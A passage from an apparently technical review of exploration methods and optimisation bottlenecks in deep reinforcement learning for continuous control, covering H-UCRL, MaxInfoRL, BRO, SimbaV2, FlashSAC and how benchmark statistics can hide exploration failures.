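Here μ is the models' average prediction and σ is their uncertainty. The planner chooses η along with the action, as if it were an extra set of controls. If the models predict a speed of 1.0 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and β = 1, the planner may plan with any speed from 0.9 to 1.1. The real robot executes only the action. For HalfCheetah, which has 6 action dimensions and 17 state dimensions, the planner sets 23 numbers instead of 6. As the models learn, σ shrinks and the extra controls lose their effect.

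To see why this can help, suppose an agent estimates that a manoeuvre has a 10% chance of earning 100, with an effort penalty of 20 whether or not it succeeds. A greedy planner averages over its uncertainty, calculates an expected return of −10, and never tries the manoeuvre. An optimistic planner assumes success, calculates a return of 80, and tries it. If the manoeuvre fails, the models learn from the result.

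### H-UCRL and action penalties

Curi and colleagues compared H-UCRL with greedy planning and with posterior sampling, which plans each episode using one model from the ensemble. They varied the penalty for large actions and ran each method with five random seeds.

- **Pendulum, with reward only near the top:** all three methods swung the pendulum up when actions were free. At a penalty weight of 0.1, greedy planning succeeded only some of the time. At 0.2, only H-UCRL succeeded reliably, while the others left the pendulum hanging.
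- **Reaching and pushing with a seven-joint arm, with dense rewards:** all three methods did equally well at every penalty tested.
- **The same reaching task with a sparse reward:** H-UCRL did better, particularly with larger penalties.
- **HalfCheetah, with a reward for speed:** H-UCRL learned faster than the others at every penalty tested, including zero.

In the two reaching tasks, the shape of the reward can matter more than whether it varies at every step. The dense version subtracts the squared distance to the target, d², so the reward changes faster the further the arm is from the target. The "sparse" version is exp(−d²/0.45²), which also varies smoothly but is nearly flat far from the target. At a distance of 0.9, moving closer raises the dense reward about 11 times as fast as the sparse one. A penalty can easily outweigh the small gain from each movement in the sparse version at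 that distance.

The clearest evidence that directed exploration can help with a dense reward comes from HalfCheetah, where greedy and posterior-sampling agents got stuck in poor local optima when the penalty was large. Curi and colleagues suggest that H-UCRL helped there because the joints must work together in complicated ways. The result comes from five seeds and agents that plan with learned models, so it doesn't show that adding an exploration bonus to SAC would have the same benefit.

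The poor results of posterior sampling are surprising, since it also uses uncertainty to explore. Curi and colleagues' explanation is that a single model may predict good outcomes for one part of a movement and bad outcomes for another, so no model in a small ensemble predicts that the whole movement will be worthwhile, whereas H-UCRL can use optimistic predictions at every step.

They also proved that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes for certain Gaussian-process models. But the bound contains a factor that can grow exponentially with episode length. If it grew by 10% per step, it would reach about 4 × 10¹⁶ over the pendulum's 400 steps. The proof therefore supports the principle but gives no useful estimate of how long a robot would take to learn.

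### MaxInfoRL and SOMBRL

*MaxInfoRL* (2024) uses an ensemble of dynamics models to calculate a bonus for an agent such as SAC, which otherwise learns without a model. The bonus approximates information gain, the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty. In a simple case where both the agent's uncertainty about an outcome and the random noise are normally distributed, the gain from one observation is

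½ · log(1 + σ²_model/σ²_noise)

If the model's uncertainty is 0.3 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the gain is 1.15. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3, the gain falls to 0.005 because one observation then provides almost no information. After n observations of the same outcome, the gain from another is roughly 1/(2n), so the bonus shrinks as the agent learns. Caron and colleagues proved under more general assumptions that such bonuses fall to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain of the dynamics and rewards.

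The paper reports that MaxInfoRL consistently outperformed the methods it was compared with on many benchmarks, including difficult control tasks that use camera images. Training its ensemble takes extra computation, and the theoretical guarantees cover only bandits. However, GAGE, which has no information bonus, learned walking and running on HumanoidBench faster than the SAC version of MaxInfoRL, so rewarding information about the dynamics was not essential for learning those tasks quickly.

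*SOMBRL* (2025) applies optimism to model-based learning on larger problems, including control from camera images. With this method, a real radio-controlled car learned a difficult parking manoeuvre in only 20 episodes. This suggests that directed exploration is practical on hardware. But learning a model can itself greatly reduce the experience needed, so we can't tell from the episode count alone how much optimism contributed.

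### Which experience counts as informative?

These methods differ most clearly when outcomes are random. Suppose an action moves a robot to position 1 or −1 with equal probability. A model that minimises squared error learns to predict 0, and its error stays at 1. An agent with a prediction-error bonus therefore always has a reason to repeat the action. Savinov and colleagues describe a maze in which the agent has the remote control for a television showing random pictures. The agent would keep changing channels instead of looking for the goal. In their experiments, the ICM agent similarly kept firing its weapon until it ran out of ammunition.

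A count-based bonus would shrink in the two-position example, because the agent soon visits both positions many times. It would last much longer if every outcome looked new, as in Chen and colleagues' corridor. A bonus for disagreement among an ensemble of models would also shrink, since with enough data all the models predict 0.

Randomness is a problem for SEE only when it affects value. If a random event leads to one of two equally good positions, the critic's error disappears. But if a reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the critic correctly learns an average of 0.5, and each observed reward still differs from it by 0.5. Griesbach and D'Eramo acknowledge that the exploring policy could get stuck on such rewards. Random movements between good and bad states would have the same effect, because the next state's value is part of the error.

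| What attracts the agent | When the attraction fades | What can mislead the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rare states (DEEP) | After many visits to similar states | Endless new but useless states, such as different ways of falling |
| Poor predictions of the next observation (ICM) | When the model predicts well | Any outcome that is impossible to predict |
| Large critic errors (SEE) | When the critic matches its targets | Random rewards, or random moves between states of different value |
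| Disagreement among dynamics models (H-UCRL, MaxInfoRL) | When the models agree | Mistakes that all the models share, or dynamics that don't matter for the task |

Even without randomness, each signal can miss a better action. An agent at the lower peak of the two-peak task may have a critic that correctly predicts every reward it receives. The errors that SEE measures are then zero, and the data contain no evidence of the higher peak. H-UCRL's ensemble doesn't help either, because it represents uncertainty about movement, and the experiments assume that the agent knows the reward function. A count of individual actions would eventually lead the agent to the higher peak, since untried actions keep their bonus whatever the critic predicts. That search is short with one joint, but with eight joints the coarse grid has 10⁸ cells.

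## Is exploration what limits learning on dense-reward benchmarks?

Exploration methods try to improve an agent's data, but better data help only if the agent can learn from them. Poor results may instead occur because agents often collect good enough data already but fail to learn a good policy from them. Researchers usually call this an optimisation problem, which includes fitting the critic as well as adjusting the actor. Yan and colleagues found a hint of this on HumanoidBench, where returns rose sharply when they changed only how existing algorithms updated their critics.

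### How could an experiment separate the two?

A low score fits both explanations. A robot that shuffles along may never have tried a proper stride, or it may have taken many good strides without learning to repeat them. Three kinds of experiment can help:

- Compare the learned policy with the best behaviour in its own data. If the data contain much better episodes, the agent had already found something it failed to learn.
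- Keep the data and change the learner. If a second learner does well with the same data, the first one's failure was not due to a lack of exploration.
- Keep the learner and change how it explores. If returns rise, exploration was at least part of the problem.

In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) removed the need for exploration by giving Q-learning the exact reward and transition probabilities for every state and action. They used eight small tasks with finitely many states and actions. Small networks still got lower returns, and their value estimates were significantly worse than the best those networks could represent, but the problem was minor with large networks.

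### Do agents match their own best episodes?

Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, made the first kind of comparison, using the measure

gap = (R_best − R_policy) / (R_best − R_initial)

R_policy is the average return of the learned policy, R_initial is the average return of the untrained policy, and R_best is the average return of the best 5% of episodes. If these are 400, 100 and 1,000, the gap is (1,000 − 400)/(1,000 − 100) = 0.67, so the learned policy achieves only a third of the improvement that the agent's best episodes reached.

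Berseth trained PPO and DQN with four random seeds per task. Across five Atari games, both algorithms achieved only a little over 30% of the performance of their best experience. The shortfall was similar when Berseth took the best 5% from recent episodes alone, so forgetting old successes does not fully explain it.

By contrast, PPO's average return on HalfCheetah, which has continuous actions and a dense reward, was close to that of its best episodes. By the logic of the test, PPO had learned what it could from its data and would have needed better data to improve. Berseth notes that HalfCheetah is no longer difficult for common algorithms, so there may also have been little left to learn.

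The measure can mislead in both directions. The best 5% of episodes are partly due to luck. If a policy's returns are normally distributed with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 300, its best 5% will average about 1,620, even if no policy could achieve that reliably. Berseth addressed this by using games with no randomness, where replaying the best sequence of actions reproduces its score. The learned policies still fell well short of that score.

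A small gap is harder to interpret, because either poor exploration or poor learning can produce it. In the two-peak task, a narrow policy at the lower peak averages 0.54 and its best 5% of actions earn just under 0.6. This gap is small because the policy explores too little to find the reward of 1 available elsewhere. On the simulated dog tasks, SAC's data probably contained few good episodes, yet Hussing and colleagues got SAC to learn by normalising the critic's features, without a new exploration method.

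Berseth also added the RND novelty bonus to the agents. Returns improved, but the gap widened on Montezuma's Revenge, Space Invaders and Craftax, a survival game. Berseth concludes that such optimisation problems are likely to waste the benefits of new exploration methods. However, an agent with a novelty bonus is trained to give up some task reward for novelty, so part of the wider gap may come from the bonus rather than from a failure to learn.

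The gap also tended to grow with network depth when Berseth trained PPO on HalfCheetah with six depths between 4 and 256 layers. Enlarging a network can therefore make an agent worse at using its experience.

### A failing agent with good data

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) ran the clearest experiment that reuses one agent's data for another, in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a SAC agent to make a simulated four-legged robot run, using nine updates per step, and the agent performed poorly. They then restarted SAC with new random weights but gave it the first agent's replay buffer. The new agent's returns rose quickly and approached the best possible.

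The new agent also collected its own data, so the experiment did not hold the data completely fixed. But both agents used the same exploration rule and number of updates. The failed agent's network could no longer make use of experience that was good enough to get a fresh network started.

Nikishin and colleagues call the cause the primacy bias, a tendency to overfit early experience and then learn badly from later experience. In an extreme test, they updated SAC 100,000 times on its first 100 transitions before resuming normal training. The agent had not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

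To remedy this, they reset the networks periodically and kept the replay buffer. For SAC, they replaced all the weights every 200,000 steps. Performance dropped after each reset but usually recovered within a few thousand steps. On a set of Control Suite tasks, resets raised SAC's score from 501 to 656 and the score of DrQ, which learns from camera images, from 569 to 762. These scores are interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. With ten runs per task, the 95% confidence intervals for SAC still overlapped (389 to 609 without resets and 549 to 753 with them). Resets helped on hopping and humanoid running but made no major difference on the cheetah task, which SAC already learned reliably.

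Resets affect data collection as well as learning, because a newly reset actor behaves differently from the old one and so adds variety to the buffer. Nikishin and colleagues themselves describe a virtuous circle in which an agent that learns better goes on to collect better data.

Later researchers broadened their focus from early overfitting to plasticity, a network's ability to keep learning as its data and targets change. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a shift towards measurable causes, such as neurons that stop responding, weights that grow too large, and features that become too similar. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that stabilising gradients in deep and wide networks lets several kinds of agent benefit from the extra size.

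### BRO and larger critics

Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, trained more than 15,000 agents to find out which changes to SAC matter most. Their resulting algorithm, BRO, has a critic with about 5 million weights, roughly seven times the usual size. To keep this critic stable, BRO normalises the output of each layer, shrinks the weights slightly at every update, and periodically resets all the networks. It makes ten updates per step.

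BRO also has two features that its designers describe as optimistic. It trains on the average of its two critics' estimates instead of the lower one, and it collects data with a second actor that maximises the average estimate plus a multiple of the critics' disagreement. The second actor resembles OAC's exploration policy, except that BRO trains a network to choose optimistic actions, whereas OAC calculates the shift in actions directly.

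Nauman and colleagues tested BRO on 40 difficult tasks from the Control Suite, Meta-World (manipulation with a robot arm) and MyoSuite (simulated muscles and bones). After a million steps, it exceeded 80% of the maximum score on 33 of them. SR-SAC, a version of SAC with resets and 32 updates per step, did so on 18.

The researchers then removed one component at a time, using ten tasks and ten runs per task. Performance fell most when they shrank the critic, went back to using the lower of the two estimates, or made only one update per step. Removing the optimistic actor lowered performance by about 10%. With a critic of 26 million weights, optimistic exploration no longer improved performance.

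Another comparison changed only the network and kept BRO's exploration rule. On the dog tasks, BRO's network reached an average return of 764, while a plain network reached 167. The plain network's value estimates averaged about 120,000, although the true values cannot exceed 100. Exploration was very unlikely to succeed with such inaccurate estimates, because optimism and gradient-following both depend on them.

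But the large network was not enough by itself. SAC with the best network tested reached only about 25% of the maximum score on the ten tasks, compared with over 90% for BRO, which also uses resets, extra updates and both optimistic features.

Without its optimistic actor, BRO still has SAC's entropy bonus, so the 10% loss reflects the difference between two ways of exploring, not how much exploration matters in general. BRO's optimism is also mild, with a target Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.05 per action dimension between the two actors. If both actors had the same spread, this would shift the dog's 38 joint commands by a total of about 1.9 standard deviations, compared with 6.86 in OAC's main experiments.

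BRO's large gain from no longer taking the minimum of the two critics could come from more accurate values, better exploration or both, because the minimum affects the training targets and the actor's choices.

A ceiling effect may also explain why optimism stopped helping the largest critic. BRO already scored over 90% with the smaller critic, which left little room for improvement on these tasks.

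### From Simba to FlashSAC

The next algorithms in this line emphasise stable networks even more. The Simba network design normalises the inputs and the features inside each network. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) developed it into SimbaV2 in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*. SimbaV2 also rescales every weight vector to length 1 after each update, and scales the rewards to keep the gradients steady. Its critic predicts a distribution of returns instead of a single value.

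The table gives average scores after a million steps, with at most two updates per step. Lee and colleagues divided Gym returns by TD3's score, Control Suite returns by 1,000, and HumanoidBench returns by the score that counts as success. MyoSuite scores are success rates. The number of tasks is in brackets.

| Algorithm | Gym (5) | Control Suite, easier (21) | Control Suite, dog and humanoid (7) | MyoSuite (10) | HumanoidBench (14) | All (57) |
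|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| TD7 | 1.57 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| BRO | 1.10 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Simba | 1.15 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| SimbaV2 | 1.62 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.89 |

SimbaV2 explores only through the entropy bonus, as SAC does, yet it scored more than five times as high as SAC on the dog and humanoid tasks. Simba also lacks the optimistic actor that BRO uses, and it matched or beat BRO in every group. These results are strong evidence that SAC's low scores were not mainly due to its lack of a directed exploration method.

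Lee and colleagues tested 13 changes to SimbaV2's design, covering the inputs, the critic's outputs, the initial weights and the learning rate. None concerned exploration, so their results leave open whether better exploration would help. They say SimbaV2 uses the same settings on every benchmark, but *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) reports that SimbaV2 uses the lower of two critics' estimates on HumanoidBench and a single critic elsewhere. That choice affects which uncertain actions the actor avoids.

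SimbaV2 remains a common starting point. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on it, and *V-Simba* (2026) extends the Simba designs to control from camera images. The V-Simba experiments cover 29 tasks and include DrM as the representative of advanced exploration. This comparison can show which complete system works better, but it doesn't isolate the effect of exploration because the systems differ in many other ways.

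Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on SimbaV2, argue in *FlashSAC* that SAC's entropy bonus is often not enough to produce coherent exploration when a robot has many joints, and that exploration methods alone do not fix slow and unstable training. FlashSAC therefore combines a stabilised network of 2.5 million weights with 1,024 parallel simulations, and makes only two updates for every 1,024 new transitions.

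FlashSAC sets its entropy target to match a standard deviation of 0.15 per joint on every task, compared with about 0.09 under SAC's common target. It also reuses each random draw of noise for several steps, which correlates the noise in time with less overhead than pink or OU noise across many simulations. Kim and colleagues found that removing this repetition slowed learning and lowered scores, so exploration still made a difference to an agent whose critic was already large and stable.

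### Do the benchmarks hide exploration failures?

One reply to the optimisation explanation is that the standard benchmarks contain few of the problems that directed exploration should solve. Most of their dense rewards rise smoothly as the robot moves faster or gets closer to a target, so agents can make large gains through a series of small improvements. Even agents with no action noise did fairly well in Raffin and colleagues' experiments.

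*Solving Deep Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Linear Policy Networks* used evolution strategies to train policies with a single linear layer between observations and actions. These policies can solve standard benchmarks, which suggests that the tasks are simpler than the complexity of deep reinforcement learning algorithms implies. This does not show that the policies are easy to find, because evolution strategies explore by changing the whole policy at once, whereas SAC randomizes individual actions.

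Results differ on tasks designed to have strong local optima. GAGE's controlled randomness solved five robot tasks on which PPO failed with its default settings, and DEVOTE got past walls that stopped SAC. Neither study tested SimbaV2 or BRO on those tasks, so we don't know whether a better critic would also have escaped the local optima. In the two-peak task, a better critic would not escape the lower peak, however well it fitted the rewards nearby.

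The two explanations also overlap, because a critic with accurate slopes leads the actor to useful actions that a poor critic would miss. When SimbaV2 beats SAC, it learns more from each transition and collects different ones. The data, in turn, affect how well the critic learns. Fu and colleagues found that Q-learning generally did better when its training data covered a broader range of states and actions, even when those data differed greatly from what the current policy would produce.

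Swapping replay buffers would help to separate these effects. Researchers could train SAC and SimbaV2 separately, save both buffers, and then start new agents of each kind from each buffer. If SimbaV2 did well from SAC's data, SAC's main problem was learning from the data it had. If SAC did well only from SimbaV2's data, its main problem was collecting the right experience. The new agents would have to keep acting in the environment, as in Nikishin and colleagues' experiment, because an agent that learns passively can fail even with good data. In the main comparisons of BRO and SimbaV2, each version instead collected its own data from the start.

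### How much can a comparison detect?

The reported gains from many exploration methods are about 10%, which is hard to distinguish from chance. If the standard deviation of returns between runs is 20% of their average, a study needs about 63 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% improvement at the 5% significance level. Lee and colleagues' design study used three runs per task, *V-Simba* used five and BRO's ablations used ten.

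Averaging over many tasks makes smaller effects detectable. With ten runs on each of ten tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 3%, so BRO's experiment could plausibly detect an average loss of 10%, but it could not reliably show which tasks had losses. Single runs provide much weaker evidence. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026), which concerns games with discrete actions, compared variants of its method on ten games with one run each. The largest effect it discusses, a median drop of 22.7 percentage points, was not statistically significant.

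The interquartile mean can hide the failures that exploration methods are meant to fix. If an agent scores 0.9 on eight of ten tasks and gets stuck at 0 on the other two, the interquartile mean discards the lowest quarter of runs, including every failure, and comes to 0.9. If a new method also scored 0.9 on the other two tasks, the ordinary mean would rise from 0.72 to 0.9, but the interquartile mean would not change. The interquartile mean helps keep a few lucky runs from inflating the score, but researchers who study local optima also need to report results for each task.

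Tuning can bias a comparison in either direction. An untuned baseline, for example, makes a new method look better than it is, so Nauman and colleagues ran both an original and a tuned version of SAC. The tuned version, which was the better baseline, made two updates per step instead of one and had a different entropy target, so it differed from the original in exploration as well as learning.

Tuning a baseline separately for every task can hide an exploration problem. Yan and colleagues tried eight entropy weights for PPO on each of their tasks, looking for one that would let the agent escape the local optimum. The learning curve for the best weight leaves out the experience used to test the other seven. If each run takes the same number of steps, the full search uses eight times as much experience as the curve shows.

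The choice of tasks can change how algorithms rank. TD7 nearly equalled SimbaV2 on the five Gym tasks but scored only a quarter as much as SimbaV2 on the dog and humanoid tasks. Nauman and colleagues found that CrossQ, one of the best algorithms on selected Gym tasks, did not keep its advantage on their 40 tasks. They had chosen those 40 because earlier algorithms did badly on them, whether from poor exploration or poor learning.

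Even with a fixed set of tasks, the scoring affects how much each task contributes to the overall score. Gym scores can rise well above 1 because they are relative to TD3, whereas Control Suite scores cannot exceed 1. The five Gym tasks make up 9% of Lee and colleagues' collection but account for more than a third of SimbaV2's overall improvement over Simba. An exploration method that helped only on the seven dog and humanoid tasks could add at most 0.03 to SimbaV2's overall score of 0.89.
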